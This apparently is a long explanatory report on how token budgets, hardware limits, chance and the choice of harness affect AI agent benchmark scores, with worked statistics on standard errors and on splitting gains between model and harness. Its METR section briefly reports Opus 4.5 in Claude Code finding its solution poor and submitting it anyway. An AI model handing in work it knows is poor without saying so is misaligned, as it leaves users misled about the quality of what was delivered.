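Besides adding search tools, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a router that chose different instructions and tools for each kind of task, made the agent reopen and inspect the office documents it had produced, and added a safeguard against sending emails that the user wanted only as drafts. But the basic design stayed simple. The harness never shortened its history, and its final check never rejected anything. Several models reached a good version of their harness early and then made it worse.

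Improving the harness cost more than $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol and less than $40 with GLM-5.2, which still gained 13.8 points. An edited harness can also lower scores on some of the tasks it is meant to improve. When GLM-5.2 did the tasks, Qwen3.7-Max's edits to the harness raised GLM-5.2's overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

Newer benchmarks test for this kind of damage. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists one that measures how much an agent forgets as its harness changes and another that checks whether a model can still improve a harness when some of the feedback is wrong.

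## How much do token budgets, hardware and chance change a score?

An agent's score can change by several points, even with the same model and harness, if the tester allows more tokens, uses a machine with more memory, or gets lucky. Neighbouring entries on a leaderboard often differ by about that much.

### Success against tokens

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents unusually large token budgets and recorded how many tokens each had used when it first answered correctly. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one ReAct harness. Each model made ten runs per task, and in half of those runs it received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the token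 budget above the largest in common use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
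| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small because the starting budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. Some published Terminal-Bench tests allow the equivalent of only 932,000 tokens, so their scores are not comparable with Terminal-Bench scores from ten-million-token runs.

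HealthBench shows that more tokens don't always help. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

The scoring rule also made large budgets look more useful. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Allowing more than one answer raised the success rate by 14 points on SWE-bench Pro and 10 on Terminal-Bench. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, the success rate fell on most benchmarks.

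AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on simulated cyberattacks. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, but uses five times as many additional tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

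### How a low cap understates newer models

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and hour-long tasks needed millions. If that trend continues, week-long tasks would need billions. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

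Newer models lose more from a low cap because they make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and repeated their successes more often, while savings in tokens were less consistent. AISI's estimates of the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks show how much the cap matters:

| Model | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
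|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

For models released over the past year, the growth trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months with the smaller budget, they would double roughly every three months with the larger one. The choice of budget therefore adds uncertainty to time horizons, as the choice of tasks does.

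AISI kept the low token cap in earlier work because without it the models passed too many tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. The cap is a reasonable way to compare models once the tasks are too easy, but the resulting horizon describes what the models can do with a limited number of tokens.

Large token budgets are expensive. Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode asks agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many coding benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10 per task, while a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. The MirrorCode leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original paper used a different set of tasks and mostly a limit of one billion tokens, so Epoch AI warns against comparing its scores with those on the leaderboard.

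### Reporting cost beside success

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends treating cost as a separate result, because agents keep completing more real-world work as spending rises. Chen and colleagues report the average cost of a run beside each score on their healthcare benchmark. The last column shows the cost per success, which is that average divided by the success rate.

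| Agent | pass@1 | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 28.0% | $6.47 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 20.9% | $1.29 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw | 17.3% | $11.48 | $66 |

The agent in the last row costs the most and succeeds least often, so there is little reason to choose it. The choice between the other two depends on how much a failure costs. The last column includes only the price of running the agent, but a wrong submission to an insurer can cost far more than that.

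Raw token counts are a poor measure of cost, because providers charge less for cached tokens, which they have recently processed. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) therefore sets a weighted budget of five million tokens. An output token counts as two, a new input token as one and a cached input token as a tenth. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 10 million cached ones uses 1.9 million of its budget, although the raw total is 10.7 million.

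Evaluators can also compare agents with what people achieve for the same money. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, so an agent would have to find improvements for less than that to be worth using.

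### Memory and time limits

The computer that runs the tasks can change a score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, which ranged from shutting down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount to setting no limit at all.

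Success was six percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one. As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, crashes and similar errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success didn't clearly change, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost four because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before.

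One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models installed a large set of data-science packages, which exhausted a small container's memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A memory limit can therefore change which of two models scores higher. Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and a fivefold increase in memory added 1.54 points.

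Anthropic found that time limits also matter in some set-ups but gave no figure for their effect. A time limit acts as a token limit that depends on server speed. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench corresponded to about 7.3 million tokens, and a slower server would have produced fewer. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it did not measure this.

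Benchmark maintainers have started to correct for such limits. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had given valid solutions too few resources to finish. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose new resource limits and gave every task eight hours. The strongest models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

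### The standard error of a score

Even with identical budgets and hardware, a score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. Its standard error is the typical distance between the score and the agent's true success rate on tasks of that kind. For one run on each of n unrelated tasks, with a success rate of p, it is:

**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

The standard error of a 50% success rate on 100 tasks is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. On 45 tasks it is about 7.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 45 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%.

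Part of this error comes from differences between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured these differences by running three models in two harnesses, at two temperature settings, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at a temperature of zero, and runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

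The rest of the error comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and repeating runs does nothing to reduce it. With m runs per task, the formula becomes:

**standard error = √((B + W / m) / n)**

W is the average of q(1 − q) across tasks, where q is the agent's chance of passing a particular task. It measures how unpredictable individual runs are. B is the variance of q across tasks, so it is large when the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

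The imaginary agents A and B from earlier are the two extremes, since A always gets the same result on a given task and B has an even chance of success on every task. The last row uses the earlier estimate that GPT-5 gets mixed results on a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

| Standard error on 100 tasks, in points | 1 run per task | 3 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
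| Agent A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Agent B | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Agent like GPT-5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Bjarnason and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for a real agent. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% over ten runs in the simpler harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The first formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single run of 500 tasks. Differences between runs account for a quarter of the variance, so averaging ten runs lowers the standard error only to about 1.9. Running ten times as many tasks once each would lower it to 0.7.

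Repeated runs are enough to find out which of two agents is better at these exact 500 tasks. The choice of tasks matters only for estimating how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, which most people need to know because they will use the agent on tasks outside the benchmark.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Comparing two agents requires fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones, because an unusually hard task usually lowers both scores. The analysis should then use the difference between their scores on each task, a method called a paired comparison.

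Suppose one agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and another passes 50. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is seven points, so the ten-point gap could easily be chance. But suppose the agents had the same result on 80 tasks, the first alone passed 15 others, and the second alone passed the remaining 5. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.20 − 0.10²) / 100), or 4.4 points. Two equally good agents would split 20 disagreements at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. So the same two scores are much stronger evidence when the results for each task are public.

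Related tasks make a score less certain, because they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If tasks come in groups of g, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the variance of the score is 1 + (g − 1)r times what it would be if the tasks were unrelated. The 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro come from 11 projects, or about 66 tasks per project. A correlation of only 0.05 would make the variance about four times as large and raise the standard error at 50% success from 1.8 points to 3.8. Comparing two models on the same tasks doesn't solve this problem if one model is better at particular projects.

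MirrorCode's leaderboard has 90 runs per model, but they cover only 15 programs, each attempted three times in each of two programming languages. At 50% success, 90 independent results would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If every run of a program had the same outcome, the 90 runs would amount to only 15 independent results, and the standard error would be about 13 points. Careful analysts therefore treat the program as the unit of analysis, for example by resampling whole programs rather than single runs when they bootstrap a confidence interval.

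### The smallest difference a leaderboard can support

The table below shows how large a gap between two scores must be to fall outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. It assumes one run per task, success rates near 50% and unrelated tasks. The paired column also assumes that the two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, which is realistic because even two runs of the same agent on ComponentBench differed on 17% of tasks.

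| Tasks | Only the two scores known | Paired results known |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 21 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 731 | 5 points | 3 points |

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference if that difference is about 1.4 times as large as these values. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend making this calculation, called a power analysis, before choosing the number of runs. With paired results, detecting a true three-point difference would take about 1,700 tasks.

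Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a typical leaderboard, with 89 tasks. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI first at 87.4% ± 1.8, followed by Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.8% ± 2.3. These margins probably cover only differences between runs. One run of 89 tasks at 87.4% has a standard error of 3.5 points, and repeated runs could reduce it to 1.8 only if the agent had much the same chance of passing every task. If single runs of the two agents differed on 15% of tasks, the gap between their scores would have to reach eight points to rule out chance. Five runs per task might lower that to about six. The 3.6-point lead is therefore too small to show that the first agent is better at this kind of work. Claude Fable 5 scores 3.3 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, which is also too small a gap to show that Claude Code is the better harness for it. Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 has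 only 66 tasks, so gaps there would have to be even larger at similar success rates.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the testers document and match their hardware settings. That threshold is too low for a benchmark with about 100 tasks, where a lead of less than six to nine points is weak evidence that one agent is better, even when both ran with the same budget on the same hardware. Anthropic puts the ordinary statistical interval at one to two points, but an interval that narrow would require well over a thousand unrelated tasks.

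## How can a model's gains be separated from its harness's?

When a new agent scores higher than an old one, the gain may come from the model, the harness or the way the two work together. Developers often replace both at once, and researchers can't tell from the two scores alone which change helped. They can set up the comparison in four ways, each suited to a different question.

| Design | What it shows | What it leaves open |
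|---|---|---|
| Several models in one harness | Which model does better in that harness | Whether the order would change in another harness |
| One model in several harnesses | How much the harness matters to that model | Whether other models would gain as much |
| Every model in every harness (a crossed design) | Average differences between models and between harnesses, plus the interaction | Models and harnesses outside the study |
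| Each model in its best harness | How good an agent people can currently build around each model | Whether a lead comes from the model or from more work on its harness |

The interaction is the part of a gain that appears only with a particular combination of model and harness. Measuring it requires a crossed design, in which each model is tested with each harness.

Open leaderboards tend to compare each model in its best harness, because developers submit whatever scores highest. In Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*, the top three entries for Terminal-Bench 2.1 all pair a model with its developer's own product: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. This suits a buyer who wants the best available agent. But if developers choose the harness by its score on the test tasks, the winning score is partly luck. Suppose a developer tries five equally good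 harnesses on 100 tasks, a third of which the agent passes on some runs and fails on others. Reporting the best of the five scores adds nearly three points by chance.

Even entries that name the same harness may have used different versions of it. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by 4.2 points, and both ran in Codex, but OpenAI changed Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra.

### A worked attribution

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for four Claude models in two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in Hard, its most difficult version, the agent gets only a paper's code and must install the software it needs. The harnesses are CORE-Agent, which the leaderboard's team built for this benchmark, and a version of Claude Code that the researcher Nicholas Carlini adapted to it. Each agent ran once on 45 tasks.

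| Model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 28.9% (13 tasks) | 46.7% (21 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1% (23 tasks) | 42.2% (19 tasks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37.8% (17 tasks) | 62.2% (28 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2% (19 tasks) | 77.8% (35 tasks) |

Suppose a laboratory replaces Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent with Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Its score rises by 15 tasks, or 33.3 percentage points. How much of that gain is attributed to the model depends on whether the laboratory changes the model or the harness first.

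| Order of changes | Credit to the model | Credit to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then harness | 8.9 points | 24.4 points |
| Harness, then model | 15.6 points | 17.8 points |
| Average of the two orders | 12.2 points | 21.1 points |

The orders disagree because the new model solves four more tasks than the old one in CORE-Agent but seven more in Claude Code. This difference of three tasks, or 6.7 points, is the interaction between model and harness, and averaging the orders gives each side half of it. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint venture's profit among partners who earn more together than apart. The equal split is a fair convention, but it is chosen rather than derived from the data.

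The attribution is also very uncertain because there are only 45 tasks. Treating the four scores as independent gives both averages a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The harness probably helped, but the model's contribution could be anywhere from about −2 to 26 points. The difference between the two contributions always equals the difference between the scores of Sonnet 4 in Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 in CORE-Agent. Here that difference is only four tasks, which is too few to show that the harness contributed more than the model.

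The split between model and harness also depends on the reasoning budget. For CORE-Agent runs with a larger budget, the leaderboard lists 33.3% for *Claude Sonnet 4 High (May 2025)* and 44.4% for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. Using these runs, the total gain is 28.9 points, with 13.3 credited to the model and 15.6 to the harness. The harness's share falls from 63% to 54%.

Scoring errors could matter too. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the leaderboard's team checked Opus 4.5's results by hand. The team accepted answers to eight tasks that the scorer had handled badly, and removed another task because a dataset was no longer online. These changes raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 77.8% to 95.5%. The team did not publish a similar correction for the two Sonnet models. It reports that many of the errors were found only when a strong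 agent solved a task in an unexpected but valid way, so the original scores may understate the performance of better agents most.

### Following one harness over time

When a series of models is tested in one harness, the measured progress can depend on which harness is used. In the table above, the score rose between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 by 31 points in Claude Code but by only 13 in CORE-Agent. In the leaderboard's general-purpose harness, the newer model seemed no better than the older one, as the pages for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* both list a score of 33.3%.

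Comparing models in only one harness can mislead, as the two Opus models show. Opus 4.5 solved four fewer tasks than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 16 more in Claude Code. Averaging these differences gives a model gain of six tasks, which doesn't match the result in either harness. When the model's effect depends this much on the harness, a report should give all four scores.

The best-known fixed-harness series uses mini-swe-agent, the minimal command-line harness, on SWE-bench Verified. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed public records that include scores of 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 69.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, released nine months later. Bulut excluded both runs because their task-by-task results contradict the reported totals, with one file marking every task as failed. As a result, nobody can use the files to check which tasks account for the gain.

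Using the same harness also doesn't correct for leaked test data. The problem reports in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public, so a newer model may have been trained on more of them. A gain from memorized fixes looks the same as a gain in programming ability, but testing on new or private tasks can separate the two.

### Crossing models and harnesses

*When Agents Fail*, one of the largest crossed studies, ran four open-weight models in four harnesses: OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi and DeepAgents. It matched the tools, budgets and stopping conditions but left each harness's own prompts and methods in place. Three of the models completed all six benchmarks with four runs per task, for a total of 72 configurations and 35,472 scheduled attempts. The fourth model missed two benchmarks because it can't process images.

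Changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36% and MiniMax M3 scored 31% in Codex CLI, but in OpenCode DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 32% and MiniMax M3 scored 63%. A harness that worked well for a model on one benchmark could also work poorly for it on another. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long contexts, MiniMax M3 scored 87% in Codex CLI and no more than 24% in any other harness.

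None of the four harnesses comes from the developer of one of these models, so differences in fit can arise even when the model and harness come from different companies. The causes are often unclear. On ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode but 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi, even though almost every Codex CLI and Pi run ended normally. In 40% of the Pi runs, the model planned an action in its reasoning and then produced neither a tool request nor a message. This probably isn't the main cause of the low score, because those runs scored only about a point lower than the other Pi runs.

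An analysis of variance can also be run on the published averages to divide the variation in scores into shares for the model, the harness and a remainder. The model's share is based on how far each model's average across harnesses is from the overall average, and the harness's share is calculated the same way. The remainder reflects chance and the interaction between model and harness. The next table gives these shares for the four benchmarks that all four models completed, along with results from two other studies.

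| Data | Models | Harnesses | Share due to model | Share due to harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Fail*, LOCA-Bench | 4 | 4 | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| *When Agents Fail*, SWE-bench tasks | 4 | 4 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| *When Agents Fail*, Terminal-Bench 2 | 4 | 4 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| *When Agents Fail*, VitaBench (customer services) | 4 | 4 | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| *MedicalHarness*, average of four kinds of task | 5 | 5 | 58% | 12% | 30% |
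| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The share of an agent's performance that comes from its model depends on the benchmark. With the same four models and four harnesses, that share ranges from 9% to 86% across benchmarks.

The medical results come from Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each on 107 tasks, and served every model from their own machines so that only the harness changed. This design let them separate the interaction between model and harness (12%) from variation between repeated runs (18%). On questions about long patient histories, switching models moved scores more than switching harnesses across all five models, but less across the three models in their main comparison.

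Wang and colleagues also found that much of the difference between harnesses came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. On the two kinds of task that require an answer, the share of runs that delivered one differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, average scores usually differed by only two to six points. A harness can therefore raise a score substantially by getting the agent to deliver more answers, even if the answers themselves are not much better.

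Bulut used public leaderboard entries instead of new runs. His statistical model treats the outcome of each task as follows:

**log-odds of success = model + harness + pair − difficulty of the task**

The "pair" term includes the interaction between model and harness, along with chance and hidden differences such as a newer version of the harness. The statistical model needs overlap between models and harnesses to separate their effects. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models appear in only one harness, and for most of those entries the data can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. The harness's estimated share of the variance is 38% when all 166 runs are used, but 14% (interval 2% to 39%) when only the 35 runs with overlapping models and harnesses are kept.

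The Terminal-Bench data overlap much more and give a tighter estimate. But the harness's 8% share of the variance understates its importance, because variance squares every difference. The variance between models was about 11 times the variance between harnesses, so the typical difference between models was about 3.3 times the typical difference between harnesses. On a task that an agent passes half the time, a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise its chance of success to about 61%.

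Bulut's most practical test was to predict the score of a model and harness that appeared in the data separately but not together. On Terminal-Bench, his predictions were off by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 when he used the average of the same model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, that average did slightly better than his full statistical model, so knowing the harness as well as the model added little to the predictions. But teams choose which combinations to submit and probably leave out the poor ones, which would make harnesses look more alike than they are.

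*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a different conclusion on the same benchmark. It statistically separates the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, and reports that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model. It also finds that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. The paper and Bulut disagree partly because they answer different questions. The gain from choosing the best option, which matters to an agent's developer, depends on a few extreme cases and on the starting point. A share of variance describes all the entries, so it is more useful for interpreting a whole leaderboard.

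Small crossed studies need repeated runs to distinguish an interaction between model and harness from chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% on a set of customer-service tasks, then 87% when the researchers repeated the test with the same settings. That 14-point gap is about half the largest difference between harnesses for any model in the study, which was 27 points.

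### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR normally measures time horizons in its own simple harnesses, and critics have suggested that models would do much better in commercial coding products. In February 2026 METR compared the two kinds of harness on its enlarged task suite, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is a METR harness in which one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

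METR then resampled the results, as it does for its confidence intervals, and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second favoured Triframe.

Codex and Claude Code may have had no advantage because both are designed mainly for use with a person who checks in on the work, whereas agents do METR's tasks alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

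METR checked for ways the test might have been unfair to the products. It corrected scores where stray spaces or line breaks had made right answers count as wrong, and gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the horizon. But it did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may suit Codex better, and considered its adaptations of both products rough. The results are stronger evidence against a large advantage for these two pairs than against a moderate one.

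Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score on CORE-Bench when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent as its harness. This is consistent with METR's result because METR compared Claude Code with a different harness, ReAct. ReAct let Opus 4.5 work about as well as it could on METR's tasks, while CORE-Agent apparently held it back on CORE-Bench. A statement such as "Claude Code adds 36 points" means little unless it names the harness that Claude Code replaced.

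The score gap between two harnesses can also depend on the budget for each task. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, but raising the budget for each task closed the gap. The models could do the work in Terminus-2 but needed longer, so a researcher who set a tight time limit would have mistaken Codex's greater speed for greater ability.

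### The Binding Constraint Thesis

The boldest claim for harnesses comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Their Binding Constraint Thesis holds that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability, scores often vary as much between harnesses as between models, or more. They compare two quantities:

- **Harness variance** is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over models.
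- **Model variance** is the variance of scores across models in one harness, averaged over harnesses.

Their theoretical argument overstates how much recovery from mistakes depends on the harness. It treats the agent as a control system in which the model receives only what the harness gives it and retains only what the harness keeps. They conclude that recovery is a property of the harness and that a better model can't replace it. But in a minimal harness such as mini-swe-agent, the harness passes the error message back and the model determines how to respond. Strong models in that harness score within about two points of the same models in elaborate ones.

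Zhang and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. They built three harnesses. The minimal one neither retried nor shortened its history, the improved one did both, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
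| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. The analysis of variance used above attributes 88% of the variance to the harness and 3% to the model, nearly the reverse of Bulut's result for Terminal-Bench.

The experiment shows that a better harness can add 8 to 13 points to a good model. But it is weak evidence for the thesis, because the choice of models and harnesses largely determined the ratio in advance. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, then built harnesses that ranged from deliberately poor to elaborate. Testing three models of very different strength in three good commercial harnesses would probably have reversed the ratio.

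The models' scores were so close that chance could account for nearly all the variance between them. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified give a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. With that much random variation, three identical models would show a model variance of about 2.0 in this experiment, compared with the observed 2.4. The ratio of 7.8 therefore mostly compares the harness's effect with noise.

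Zhang and colleagues also point out that the order of two models reversed between harnesses in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses, because any two models can switch order in at most two of the three pairs of harnesses. But if the models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, all six reversals would still occur almost half the time.

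Their accounting also favours the harness. In one statement of the thesis, they add the interaction to the harness's share and compare the total with the model's share alone, although the interaction belongs to both. On the SWE-bench tasks in *When Agents Fail*, the model, the harness and their interaction each account for about a third of the variance. This method would therefore attribute about two-thirds to the harness, but adding the interaction to the model's share would attribute the same amount to the model.

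Zhang and colleagues say that a crossed experiment on long tasks with comparable models would count against the thesis if model variance exceeded harness variance. *MedicalHarness* found larger model variance on all four of its kinds of task, but its models were small open-weight ones, not leading models. Bulut's results conflict with the thesis as a general claim, but his data mix weak and strong models, and the thesis covers only comparable ones. That restriction makes the thesis hard to refute, because if "comparable" means that the models get similar scores, model variance is small by definition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability and that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used to choose models.

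For people choosing among the few best models, the harness can easily matter as much as the model, because those models perform almost equally well. On SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models differed by 4.9 points in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. The model matters more when the choice is between a leading model and a small, cheap one. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a study of automatically improved harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%. That was Haiku 4.5's best result with any harness in the comparison, yet it was only about eight points above its score in mini-swe-agent.

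### When the model learns the harness

All four designs treat the model and the harness as separate parts. The hardest problem for attribution is that developers now train models inside particular harnesses, so the two are not fully separate. OpenAI trains its Codex models with the Codex harness present. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team suspects that Anthropic tuned the Claude 4.5 models to Claude Code, which would explain why Opus 4.5 gained so much from that harness and the older Opus 4.1 did not. The scores also fit the team's other explanation, which is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models and hindered strong ones.

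Training can also move a gain from the harness into the model. Suppose a harness makes the agent test its work before finishing, and this raises an old model's score from 50% to 60%. The developer then trains a new model on successful runs from that harness, and the new model learns to test its work unprompted. It scores 60% with or without the checking step. Evaluators who compare the two models without that step will find that the new model scores ten points higher, while those who compare harnesses using the new model will find that the step adds nothing. Both findings are correct about the agents as they are now, but neither shows that the improvement began in the harness.

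For the same reason, no harness is neutral. Even a minimal harness favours models with plenty of practice at the command line, while a model that learned a different set of tools has to work in an unfamiliar way. Small details can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which they hid an agent's tools behind a search function. After finding a tool, Qwen3.6 was supposed to run it through a separate command, but it kept calling the tool directly by name, and the harness rejected the request. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on one set of tasks. The model recovered and scored the same as before, but it used three times as many tokens.

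Testing a model in harnesses it was not trained in would give better evidence of a general improvement. *When Agents Fail* recommends training models on the same tasks in several harnesses and then testing them in unseen ones. A gain that persists in an unfamiliar harness very probably comes from the model. If the gain disappears, it comes from the combination of model and harness, though it may still be valuable to customers who use the developer's own product. Outsiders can rarely run this test properly because developers seldom publish which harnesses they used in training.

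The leaderboard's team expects joint training to affect competition too. A company that makes both the model and the harness can fit them to each other, while independent developers have to adapt their harnesses to every new model. If that is right, the interaction between model and harness will probably grow, and comparisons in an independent harness will be less representative of how people actually use the leading models.

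### What evaluators should report

Zhang and colleagues propose publishing every score with a "harness card" that describes the agent's environment and budgets, tools, context management, retry rules, logs, checks and permissions. To attribute a gain, they recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, scorer, model settings and stopping rules. They also want evaluators to report the variance between models and between harnesses, the size of the interaction between model and harness, and the number of times the models' ranking changes.

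Two models in two harnesses are enough to detect a large interaction but not to support a general ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calculated how dependable rankings are on nine benchmarks from Princeton's leaderboard. Its measure runs from 0, where a ranking is all noise, to 1, where it would be the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

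More tasks can't close that gap. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches:

**M / (M + I / h)**

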